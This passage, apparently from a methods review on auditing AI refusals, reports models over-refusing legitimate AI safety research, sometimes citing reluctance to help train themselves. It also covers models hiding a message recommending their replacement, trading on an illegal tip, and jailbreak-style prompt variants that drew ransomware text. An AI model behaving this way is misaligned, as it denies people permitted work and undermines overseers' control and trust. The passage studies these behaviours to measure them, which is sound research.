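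Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 refuse equally often but have very different confusion rates, which the authors take as evidence that Qwen 3 refuses more consistently. The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because every part of the score rises as the two prompts become more different. A model that refused one prompt and accepted an almost identical one would therefore score close to zero on that pair. Qwen 3's low score could mean that its refused prompts closely resemble prompts it accepted. The five neighbours can come from any seed, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. The confusion rate also exaggerates small gaps, because all nine indices lie between 0.670 and 0.754 and the cut-off is near the top of that range.

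A simpler measure would be the share of seeds for which a model refuses some variants and answers others, but this can't be calculated from the index.

The meaning filter is also loose, requiring a similarity score of only 0.60. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which rewords the instructions given to judge models, cites 0.80 as a common threshold for high similarity, and its own paraphrases averaged 0.93, though scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable. ParaGuard describes one group of 436 prompts as similar on the surface but changed in meaning, and those prompts stayed in the test. That group has the highest confusion rate in Mistral 7B's results, 64 percent, but the percentages imply that this is nine refusals out of 14, too few to show where confusion is greatest.

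The labels depend on stock phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which suits older models better than newer ones. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72 percent of GPT-4o's 144 refusals without a stated reason were word for word the same, while newer models give explanations in more varied language. A phrase list may miss some of the newer models' refusals, and it may mislabel a helpful answer that opens with "sorry to hear that" as a refusal.

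Rewording can also change the form of a response without changing the decision. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight models to sort news items into categories and answer in JSON, a structured data format. One paraphrase of the instructions cut the share of Llama 3 8B's responses with usable JSON from 95 to 15 percent, although the model mostly chose the same categories. If rewording changes the phrases in a refusal in the same way, a phrase-based judge will report a flip even though the model made the same decision both times.

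ParaGuard puts every prompt inside the same template of safety instructions. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2's original system prompt more than doubled its refusals of safe questions, so ParaGuard's template may explain part of Llama 2's 60 percent.

### Changing a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, provide better evidence that wording alone affects over-refusal. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused, replaced one word with a synonym, and collected ten responses to each version. As a control, they replaced a different word in the same prompts, which they had identified as unimportant by analyzing the model's internal activity. Across eight open models, the first replacement lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, while the control changed them by at most 2 points, about what chance would produce.

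The control separates the effect of a particular word from the effect of editing the prompt at all. But Zhang and colleagues chose the word that seemed most likely to trigger a refusal, so the 28-point effect is not what a random rewording would produce. Language models, rather than people, checked that the meaning had survived. The tested models reacted to partly different words, with only moderate agreement, so a set of variants built around one model's weak points would be unfair to that model in a comparison.

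In some prompts the trigger was a whole phrase, such as "without getting caught". Deleting the phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, but Zhang and colleagues report these results separately because the deletion changes the request.

### Variants of refused prompts in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* looks at requests that a model ought to refuse. Heverin, its author, wrote 66 base prompts for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o, all asking for material useful in cyberattacks, and confirmed that the model refused each one. He then altered each prompt in 25 ways from five families: giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail requested, adding limits, making the request hypothetical, and making it more abstract. He read and labelled the 3,274 responses himself.

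| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts with partial or full compliance | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Base prompts with at least one failure | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Failures on requests for ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Failures on requests for keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Failures on requests for malware code | 0% | 0% |

The kind of output requested mattered more than how Heverin had altered the prompt. The type of alteration had a detectable but weak association with the outcome (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.09 for both models), whereas the models failed to refuse requests for text far more often than requests for malicious code. One plausible reason is that a threatening note looks like ordinary writing. An audit that averages over all kinds of output would hide this difference.

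The failures also cluster on a minority of prompts. If GPT-4o's 4.4 percent failure rate had been spread evenly, about two thirds of the 65 base prompts would have failed at least once in 25 tries. Only 18 did, with about four failures each. Some requests get through more easily than others, but the rewording may not be responsible for the failures, because Heverin reports no repeats of the unaltered prompts. He also kept only prompts that the model had just refused, so any change in its response could only be a failure.

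Several of the alterations changed the request as well as the wording. Heverin says that they leave the requested output the same, but a high-level or non-operational description is less than the original prompt requested, and providing it may sometimes be right. Failure rates for each family, with full compliance counted separately, would help show how much this matters. Giving the model a role also changes the context, which raises separate problems.

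### Rewording a published test

The next experiments use a simulated workplace scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023. The model manages a company's share portfolio under financial pressure and receives an illegal tip about a coming merger. Trading on the tip counts as a violation. This resembles a failure to refuse, although nobody orders the model to make the trade.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, compared 36 versions of the scenario, changing names, punctuation, sentence structure or the whole text. They ran each version 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never traded on the tip. The violation rates of the other four models varied widely, and three of these models had no violations in one version but rates between 70 and 88 percent in another.

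Henselmans and Prinzhorn also measured a baseline, which Heverin's results lack, by running the original scenario in six batches of 300. The spread between batches was far smaller than the spread between wordings. One comparison changed only the name of the company, which has no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable. Llama 3.3 70B broke the law in 43 percent of runs at "Meridian Partners" and in 88 percent at "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs, the standard error on each figure is below 3 points, so chance can't explain the 45-point difference.

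On average, the published prompt led to more violations than the altered versions. To find out why, Henselmans and Libert (2026) wrote 200 new versions for *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They ran each version 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 again had no violations. Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31 percent of runs with the published prompt but almost never with the much shorter or much longer versions. Llama 3.3 broke it in over 85 percent of runs with the published prompt and about 1 percent with the much shorter versions.

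They suggest that the published scenario entered the training data of newer models, which then learned to imitate the misconduct it describes. If so, publishing a test can make a model look worse on it, even though one might expect developers to have trained the problem away. But the evidence is weak, because the fuller analysis, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, found a similar peak near the published wording in older models such as Claude Haiku 3, whose training data appears to predate publication. It suggests that this combination of length, structure and framing may lead models to commit violations whether or not they have seen it.

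The exact published wording may not be special. Qwen 3 had similar violation rates on new versions of about the same length. For Llama 3.3, just renaming the company in the earlier experiment had already produced a higher rate than the original. Length is also hard to separate from content. A much shorter version has less room for the scenario's pressure on the model, and Scheurer and colleagues found that changing the pressure changes the violation rate. A fairer test would keep the length and pressure fixed and include an unpublished scenario for comparison.

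Results from a published prompt may not hold for paraphrases of it. For Llama 3.3, an auditor who used only the original prompt would have reported a violation rate of over 85 percent, while one who used only a very short version would have reported almost no violations.

### A small test on newer models

Trainees at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, ran a broader but much smaller experiment in 2026. In five days they tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on honesty, attempts to persuade users, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each base prompt, from typos to changes of tone and framing.

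The results were mostly noise. The trainees had expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but neither pattern appeared. They used only two or three base prompts for each behaviour and four responses to each variation, so the test could have missed moderate effects. For sycophancy, however, almost all models' answers changed more between variations than between repeats of the original prompt.

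The one effect consistent across models was an increase in sycophancy when the prompt was framed as a hypothetical. More capable models seemed less affected, although that trend came largely from the older Llama models. With 26 variations and three behaviours, a few apparent effects should turn up by chance, and the trainees also worried about picking out a single result. These tests did not measure refusals, but they do show that trying many kinds of rewording on a handful of items provides little evidence about any one kind.

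### When a rewording changes the request

All these studies face the objection that a different response may be correct if a rewording suggests a different purpose. People infer what someone wants from how they ask, and a good model should too. Counting the different response as an inconsistency would penalise the model for taking the wording into account. Three pairs of harmless requests show how much wording can matter.

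Most people would take both "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "Where can I buy coke?" to be about the drink, but the second could also refer to a drug. The objection holds for this pair, because a model that asks what the user means by the second question is responding to a real ambiguity, which a similarity score would barely reflect.

A rewording might turn "How do I find out what my sister wants for her birthday?" into "How do I find out what my sister wants for her birthday without her noticing?" A strict two-way entailment check should reject the second version because it adds a condition. But birthday presents are often a surprise, so the secrecy is no reason to refuse. A model that helps with the first request but declines the second has over-refused, even though the two requests aren't equivalent.

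The third pair is "Write a letter asking my landlord to return my deposit" and "Describe what such a letter usually contains." The topic and purpose are the same, but one asks for a finished letter and the other for a description. A model should help with both. But if the letter were part of a fraud, the model might be right to refuse to write it and still describe such letters in general terms. Heverin's more abstract variants raise this problem.

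Two prompts can differ in meaning and still call for the same decision, and the decision is what matters in a test of refusals. If the model ought to refuse every variant of an item, then complying with any of them is a failure, even if the variants differ in meaning. The objection that rewording can change a prompt's meaning is therefore much more damaging to a flip rate, which is valid only if both prompts deserve the same response, than to a failure rate based on a separate judgement of each variant.

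People have to make those judgements, and they should do so without seeing the model's responses. A rater who knows that the model refused one version may look for a reason to justify the refusal. The auditor can show raters each pair in random order, include pairs whose meaning was deliberately changed to check their attention, and ask whether the two prompts request the same thing and whether a model ought to refuse each one. The *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* study had three annotators rate whether pairs of prompts set the same task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement may well be lower on borderline requests, where intent is harder to read.

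The auditor can then report results by degree of change. Suppose reworded prompts flip 6 percentage points more often than identical ones when all three raters call the pair equivalent, and 15 points more often when the raters disagree. The 6-point difference is the better estimate of the effect of wording, and some of the extra 9 points probably reflect changes in meaning. If the difference disappeared among pairs that all three raters call equivalent, changes in meaning would explain the results.

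## Changing the context around the request

A tester can reword every request and still put all the versions in the same setting. ParaGuard did this when it placed thousands of paraphrases inside one template of safety instructions. If F(c) is the model's failure rate in context c, and the auditor draws each context with probability w(c), the audit estimates

F = Σ w(c) × F(c)

A fixed template gives all the weight to one context. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of harmful items in a bare chat, 1 percent as a shop assistant, and 20 percent when it works alone with tools. An audit in the bare chat will report about 1 percent, however many items it includes. An audit that weights the three settings equally will report about 7 percent. The failure rate in real use depends on how common each setting is, so neither audit measures it, but only the second gives the auditor a chance to notice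 the 20 percent rate.

### What an auditor can vary

Six parts of the context are fairly easy to change while the request stays word for word the same. The question about the locked filing cabinet could appear in any of these settings:

| Factor | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Role | None given | The system prompt makes the model a locksmith's assistant |
| Stated purpose | None given | The user says the cabinet holds their tax records |
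| Autonomy | The model answers a person | The model works through a list of tasks alone |
| Tools | None | The model can search the web and send emails |
| Irrelevant material | None | Ten pages of office invoices come before the request |
| Earlier turns | None | The user has already asked about opening hours |

A prompt can also give the user a role, which can affect refusals in unexpected ways. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a law office could run on its own computers. They sent 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts with and without a sentence saying that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. Both roles raised refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, refused almost nothing either way.

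The next test used 1,652 paragraphs of facts from Swiss criminal judgments. Adding the supreme court sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8 to 69.0 percent in English, but only from 25.6 to 28.5 percent in German. For Apertus, a Swiss model, the rate rose from 1.1 to 19.3 percent in French and from 0.8 to 2.5 percent in German. An auditor who tested only in German would have missed most of the effect on these texts.

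Earlier turns affect refusals in much larger models too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for critical opinions about kinds of institutions. All nine complied less often, by 4 to 35 percentage points, when they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. Jordan had selected requests that Opus 5 sometimes refused, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. Still, most refusal benchmarks send each item as the first message of a conversation, although real users often make requests later in one.

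### One factor at a time, or all at once

The simplest design starts from a baseline context and changes one factor at a time. Kucherenko and colleagues did this with the user's role, sending the same prompts with and without a sentence stating it. If the refusal rate changes by more than it does between repeated runs of the same context, the added sentence is the likely cause. However, the auditor learns each factor's effect only when the other factors are at their baseline values.

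Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of harmful items at the baseline, 2 percent when it has tools, 2 percent when it works alone, and 20 percent when it has tools and works alone. An auditor who changes one factor at a time never tests the last combination, so the highest rate they see is 2 percent. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another.

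A full factorial design tests every combination. With three roles, three purposes and two settings for each of the other four factors, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 contexts, so 50 items would need 7,200 prompts before any repeats. Drawing each factor at random for every prompt covers the same combinations with fewer prompts. It also gives more precise estimates than changing one factor at a time. Suppose the auditor can collect 900 responses. Changing one factor at a time takes nine contexts with 100 responses each, so the auditor estimates the effect of autonomy by comparing 100 responses with another 100. With random draws, about 450 responses come from each autonomy setting, and all 900 also help to estimate the effects of the other five factors. If the responses are independent, the standard error for the effect of autonomy is less than half as large.

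Drawing contexts at random also has drawbacks. Two random contexts usually differ in several factors, so if the model refuses in one and complies in the other, the auditor can't tell which factor was responsible. Some combinations make no sense, such as a homework helper for nine-year-olds whose user is a supreme court lawyer, and the auditor has to exclude these before drawing. A sensible compromise is to draw contexts at random, then take the prompts where the model failed and change one factor at a time to find the cause.

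*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) shows how studying one factor can lead researchers to attribute refusals to the wrong cause. Earlier work had found that models refuse harmless requests more often when told to adopt a persona, such as a person of a particular religion or race. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues combined 15 personas with nine wordings of the instructions, which gave 135 combinations for each text. They drew ten of these per text at random and ran 16 open models on three classification tasks.

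Refusal rates varied widely by task and model. They averaged 1.4 percent when the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6 percent when they rated politeness, and 14.7 percent when they rated offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent of the time. A study limited to one task and one model might therefore have found a serious problem or none, depending on which it used. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated the effect of personas. But personas did affect some models, including Llama 3 8B, which refused to rate offensiveness 14 percentage points more often with a persona than without one.

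### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a study that varied the context for larger models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The models tested were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.5 Preview). The study found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to do the work.

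The refused tasks were legitimate, so these refusals count as over-refusal under the definitions used here. They do not show how reliably the models refuse harmful requests.

The test simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running inside Anthropic. A second model, the evaluator, received a description of a scenario and played the part of the user and the tools. The institute built each scenario from four factors:

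| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | Safety-relevant, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to blow the whistle mistakenly; or general, such as improving its mathematics |
| Research activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors |
| Replacement threat | The research is on the tested model itself, or on a different model |
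| Autonomy | The tested model works alone, or with a user |

Souly and colleagues grouped the scenarios into five sets. The sets also differ in whether the evaluator had instructions to look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's developers intend.

| Scenario set | Motivation | Replacement threat | Evaluator told to look for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | Safety | Yes | Yes |
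| Safety Research, No Threat | Safety | No | Yes |
| General Research | General | Yes | Yes |
| General Research, No Pressure | General | Yes | No |
| General Research, No Pressure, No Threat | General | No | No |

#### What moved the refusals

The research motivation had the largest effect. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused safety-relevant research much more often than general research. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 rarely refused either. Removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate under either motivation.

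That last result is odd, because the two models sometimes gave the reason that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself. If this had been the main cause, refusals should have fallen when the research was on a different model. Perhaps the models gave other reasons, or still believed that the other model would replace them, a possibility that Souly and colleagues mention. A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of what caused the refusal, and varying the suspected cause is a better test.

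Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly less often when it could reason before answering. Its reasoning sometimes began with a plan to refuse and ended with the conclusion that it was overthinking the task. Reasoning made little difference for Sonnet 4.5.

Autonomy had no clear effect on refusals, but the comparison is hard to interpret. In the autonomous runs, an automatic message told a model that had stopped to continue, and some models complied after two or three of these messages. The models could also call a tool to declare the task finished, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often did so without attempting the work. Changing autonomy therefore changed the opportunities to refuse as well as the setting. The institute ran only the safety-relevant scenarios autonomously, so it didn't test whether autonomy matters for general research.

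#### How the evaluator changed the tasks

The evaluator was originally told to get the tested model to sabotage the task secretly, and told that this required the model to believe the task was against its interests. As a result, in the general research scenarios, the evaluator sometimes changed a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching the pupils how to solve it. The tested models sometimes refused the changed task.

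When Souly and colleagues removed these instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more. They didn't run the safety-relevant scenarios without the instructions, so it isn't clear how many of the refusals in those scenarios were responses to the evaluator's additions. An auditor who has a model write the contexts should therefore read a sample of the finished prompts and check that each still contains the intended task. The evaluator could also go back and try again after a refusal, so the refusal rate depends on how the auditor counts attempts.

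The gap between models needs some caution too, because Souly and colleagues based the safety-relevant motivations on their experience with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 Preview, choosing topics likely to produce unusual behaviour. GPT-5 might have refused more often if the topics had been chosen with it in mind.

#### The newer Claude models

The institute later tested four more Claude models. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report refusal rates close to zero for Claude Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. According to UK AISI's post of the same name, the new test had 297 scenarios, which varied the motivation, the method and the replacement threat but always had the tested model working alone.

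Anthropic may have fixed the problem, and the institute calls the result an improvement over earlier models. But the newer models were tested with more scenarios, no interactive setting and a new version of the simulated workplace, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Running Sonnet 4.5 through the new scenarios would show how much of the fall came from the models. All four newer models also left some tasks partly done. They may have lacked the ability to finish, or they may have been declining less openly, which a count of refusals would miss. When asked, the tested models could also tell these scenarios from real use, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about real use.

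### A logistic model of context effects

When many factors vary at once, the auditor needs a way to separate their effects. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), another study from the institute, did this for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that the people in charge would disapprove of. In one simulated office, a model that sorts messages for the chief executive could hide one recommending that the company stop using the model. This differs from failing to refuse, because nobody asks the model to hide the message.

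They built 11 such environments and varied 12 factors in them. Six were strategic, in that they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and the company's. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or consult people. A few factors didn't fit some of the environments, but where all 12 applied there were about 7.4 million possible combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues drew each factor independently at random and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted this equation:

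P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − c₂(F₂) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, and each c is the number the fit assigns to a setting. A positive c makes the act more likely. The intercept b sets the starting level, and in the pooled fit each combination of model and environment had its own intercept. For a refusal audit, the left-hand side would be the probability of a failure, and each test item could have its own intercept because some requests get through more easily than others.

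The equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Changing one factor multiplies the odds by a constant, called the odds ratio. At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. An odds ratio of 2 doubles them to 0.0202, and converting back gives a probability of 0.0202/1.0202, or about 2 percent. The same odds ratio has a different effect on the probability at other base rates:

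| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0202 | 2.0% | +1.0 point |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.222 | 18.2% | +8.2 points |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 66.7% | +16.7 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% | +4.7 points |

An odds ratio of 2 roughly doubles a low failure rate but raises a rate of 90 percent only to about 95 percent. An auditor should also report the probabilities, because readers may care whether the failure rate rose by one point or by 17.

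#### Interactions on the odds scale

The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending computer networks in a competition. Models from 2024 refused 21.8 percent of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. Among prompts with security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0 and 28.7 percent, respectively. Campbell and colleagues call this interaction particularly striking.

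Most of the apparent interaction between security terms and mentions of authorisation comes from the higher base rate when those terms are present. Mentioning authorisation is associated with a gap of 21 percentage points with the terms, instead of 10, but the odds ratio is about 2.5 with them and 2.1 overall. The published percentages also imply that only about ten prompts contained both a security term and a mention of authorisation.

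The students chose when to mention authorisation and may have done so when a request looked risky. To check this, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts without the mention, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of those prompts would probably have received an answer on a second try anyway. If the auditor assigns the mention at random, the riskiness of the request can't explain the difference.

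#### What the model found and what carries over

Of the 12 factors, the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with the company's, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour. More irrelevant material went with more unsanctioned acts in Anthropic's models, fewer in Meta's, and almost no change in Google's.

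These effect sizes don't apply to refusals, because the behaviour is different and Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the environments until unsanctioned acts appeared. The method is still applicable, with two cautions.

Järviniemi and colleagues put a goal in the system prompt 89 percent of the time and a goal conflict in the scenario 75 percent of the time, because they expected more unsanctioned acts under those conditions. About 21 percent of all samples showed such an act, but different probabilities would have produced a different figure. They point out that even with equal probabilities, the figure would depend on which settings the researcher chose to include. The odds ratios depend less on these choices, provided that the equation fits.

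The equation may also fit poorly. It assumes no interactions, meaning that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. For a few pairs of models and environments, Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the same prompts 30 times to estimate how much of the variation any equation could predict. A version with extra factors specific to each environment captured about half of that predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. An auditor can add a term for a combination that seems important, such as tools with autonomy, but should choose it before looking at the results. The report should also give the failure rate for that combination, because an equation without the term could miss the 20 percent rate in the earlier example.

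### When context should change the answer

Sometimes a model's refusal rate should change with context, because a purpose or a role can make a request legitimate. In the institute's own work, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a researcher edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. After the researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered, Sonnet 4.5 complied, but Opus 4.5 Preview still refused. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent if we only count flips, although it may have shown better judgement.

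The auditor can deal with this by deciding the right answer for every combination of item and context before testing. Take the request "Give me the answers to Friday's chemistry test", put to three invented models ten times in each of four contexts:

| Context | Expected answer | Model A refuses | Model B refuses | Model C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' marking tool | Fulfil | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
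| The same, after ten pages of school newsletters | Fulfil | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pupils' test website | Refuse | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, after ten pages of school newsletters | Refuse | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Models A and B both refuse half the time. Model A is right every time, while model B is right half the time and its answers don't seem to depend on the context. Model C never changes its answer, but it is useless to teachers. The auditor wants the answer to change between the teachers' tool and the pupils' website. A change caused by the newsletters would be an inconsistency, because they have no bearing on the request.

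A measure called Youden's J captures the difference:

J = (refusal rate where the model ought to refuse) − (refusal rate where it ought to fulfil)

Model A scores 1, and models B and C score 0. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used J in *RefusalBench* to compare 19 models on biology research prompts. They set three risk levels in advance, using rules based on official lists, such as whether the protein came from an organism on the US register of dangerous agents. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it was only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78 percent of even the lowest-risk prompts, so its J couldn't exceed 0.22. But a rule about organisms doesn't determine whether a refusal is right, since someone working on a toxin may be developing a treatment. Weidener and colleagues say experts would still have to judge this.

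#### Instructions from the operator

Weidener and colleagues ran their main test with one short system prompt, then tried four alternatives on five models with 36 of the prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times. The percentages refused were:

| Model | No system prompt | Model given a researcher's role | User described as an approved researcher | Model told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
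| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0 to 86.7 percent (156 of 180 responses), which would look terrible in a table of flips. But the system prompt had told it to refuse doubtful requests, so much of the change may be correct. Some of it still seems wrong. Only 120 of the responses were to prompts in the two higher risk levels, so at least 36 of the 60 responses to the lowest-risk prompts, which concerned ordinary human proteins, must have been refusals.

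The changes in the other columns are harder to defend, because none of those system prompts told the model to refuse. DeepSeek R1 refused 15.0 percent of the time with no system prompt and 4.4 percent when the system prompt vouched for the user. Vouching for the user seemed to backfire with Sonnet 4.6, whose refusals on the lowest-risk prompts rose from 41.7 to 61.7 percent. Weidener and colleagues treat this as a real effect, but the increase is 12 refusals across a set of 12 prompts, so as few as three prompts could account for it.

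The Claude models' small ranges don't necessarily show good judgement. Both models refused every prompt in the two higher risk levels under every system prompt, and most of their refusals were marked as filtered by Anthropic's service. A filter that responds mainly to the topic may give steady results because the context has little effect on it.

#### Claims that the model can't check

Stated purposes are the hardest part to label, because anyone can claim to be a lawyer. Some people think an unverifiable claim should never change the answer. Others argue that most people who explain themselves are telling the truth, so a model that ignores their explanations will refuse many honest requests. The right policy probably depends on how much harm a false claim could do. The expected answer can be "refuse" for the most dangerous requests and "fulfil" for harmless ones, whatever the user says.

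Kucherenko and colleagues' prompts belong to the harmless group. A lawyer, a court official and an anonymous user should all get help summarising a published judgment, so the extra refusals were over-refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them. That might justify more caution with requests that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but not with a request to summarise a published judgment.

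Between these extremes, people will disagree about the expected answer. The auditor can have several people label each combination of item and context without seeing any responses, and mark the combinations they can't agree on as "either". No response to such a prompt counts as a failure or an over-refusal, but the auditor should report how many prompts were marked this way, since overusing "either" would make any model look good. The same stated purpose can deserve different labels depending on whether it comes from the user or the system prompt, because an operator may have checked who its users are.

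As a related precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues compared the direction of each large effect with the one they had expected on general grounds. For goal instructions and goal conflicts, the direction matched in 92 percent of cases. Even when it matched, the cause wasn't always the one they were looking for. Some recent Claude models failed to send a requested email when their goals conflicted with the company's, which counted as unsanctioned behavior. In the transcripts, the models had often asked the user for clarification first, which is reasonable when instructions conflict.

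## Random sampling and the search for failures

An auditor who draws items, wordings and contexts at random can estimate how often a model fails across the sampling frame, the stated set that the test prompts come from. That estimate doesn't show whether someone can make the model fail by trying. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 100,000. An auditor who tests 5,000 random prompts has about a 5 percent chance of seeing a failure, while a skilled tester who guesses where the model is weak may find one in an afternoon. But the tester can't tell from that one failure how common such prompts are in the frame.

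### What red-teaming measures

In manual red-teaming, people write prompts, read the responses and follow up on whatever looks promising. This produces a list of the failures they found in the time they had. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming a type of existence proof, which is valuable even without a failure rate.

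In automated red-teaming, a program produces the prompts and a judge labels the responses. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of items on which the program succeeded. Some programs use each response to choose the next prompt, so the success rate applies only to that program and the budget it was given. Others draw every prompt independently from a generator. The average over those draws is a true failure rate, but only for the prompts the generator writes.

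In agent-led red-teaming, another model conducts the whole conversation, as the evaluator does in the UK AI Security Institute's case study. The success rate depends on the agent's instructions and on how many turns and restarts it gets.

### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. It would be misleading to compare a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, and they found similar mismatches in well-known work on attacks. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89 percent of items against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 percent for an older method. However, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings for their own method and kept the most promising of the 392, while the older method got one response per item. An attack that succeeds on 1 percent of tries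 has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the extra tries alone could produce a large gap.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated tries, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per item under every setting. The chance of success on a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. The share of items with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more items went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They also sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. That study's best attack had scored 88 percent, but with a different judge.

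Some of that 83 percent probably comes from the requests themselves. The 160 requests were supposed to break companies' usage policies, but they included questions about how to use dating apps and how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers such questions helpfully gets a worse safety score.

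The success criterion matters too. If a model's true failure rate is α, the rate that an auditor measures is on average

measured rate = (share of failures the judge catches) × α + (share of refusals the judge mislabels) × (1 − α)

A judge that is 80 percent accurate on each of two models can still make one look less safe when both fail half the time. If it catches 76 percent of the first model's failures and mislabels 16 percent of its refusals as failures, the measured failure rate is 46 percent. If those figures are 90 and 30 percent for the second model, its measured rate is 60 percent, which is 14 points higher. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical example of how judging affects measured rates. In tests on four commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reports higher success rates when a program looked for refusal phrases than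 when a model judged the responses.

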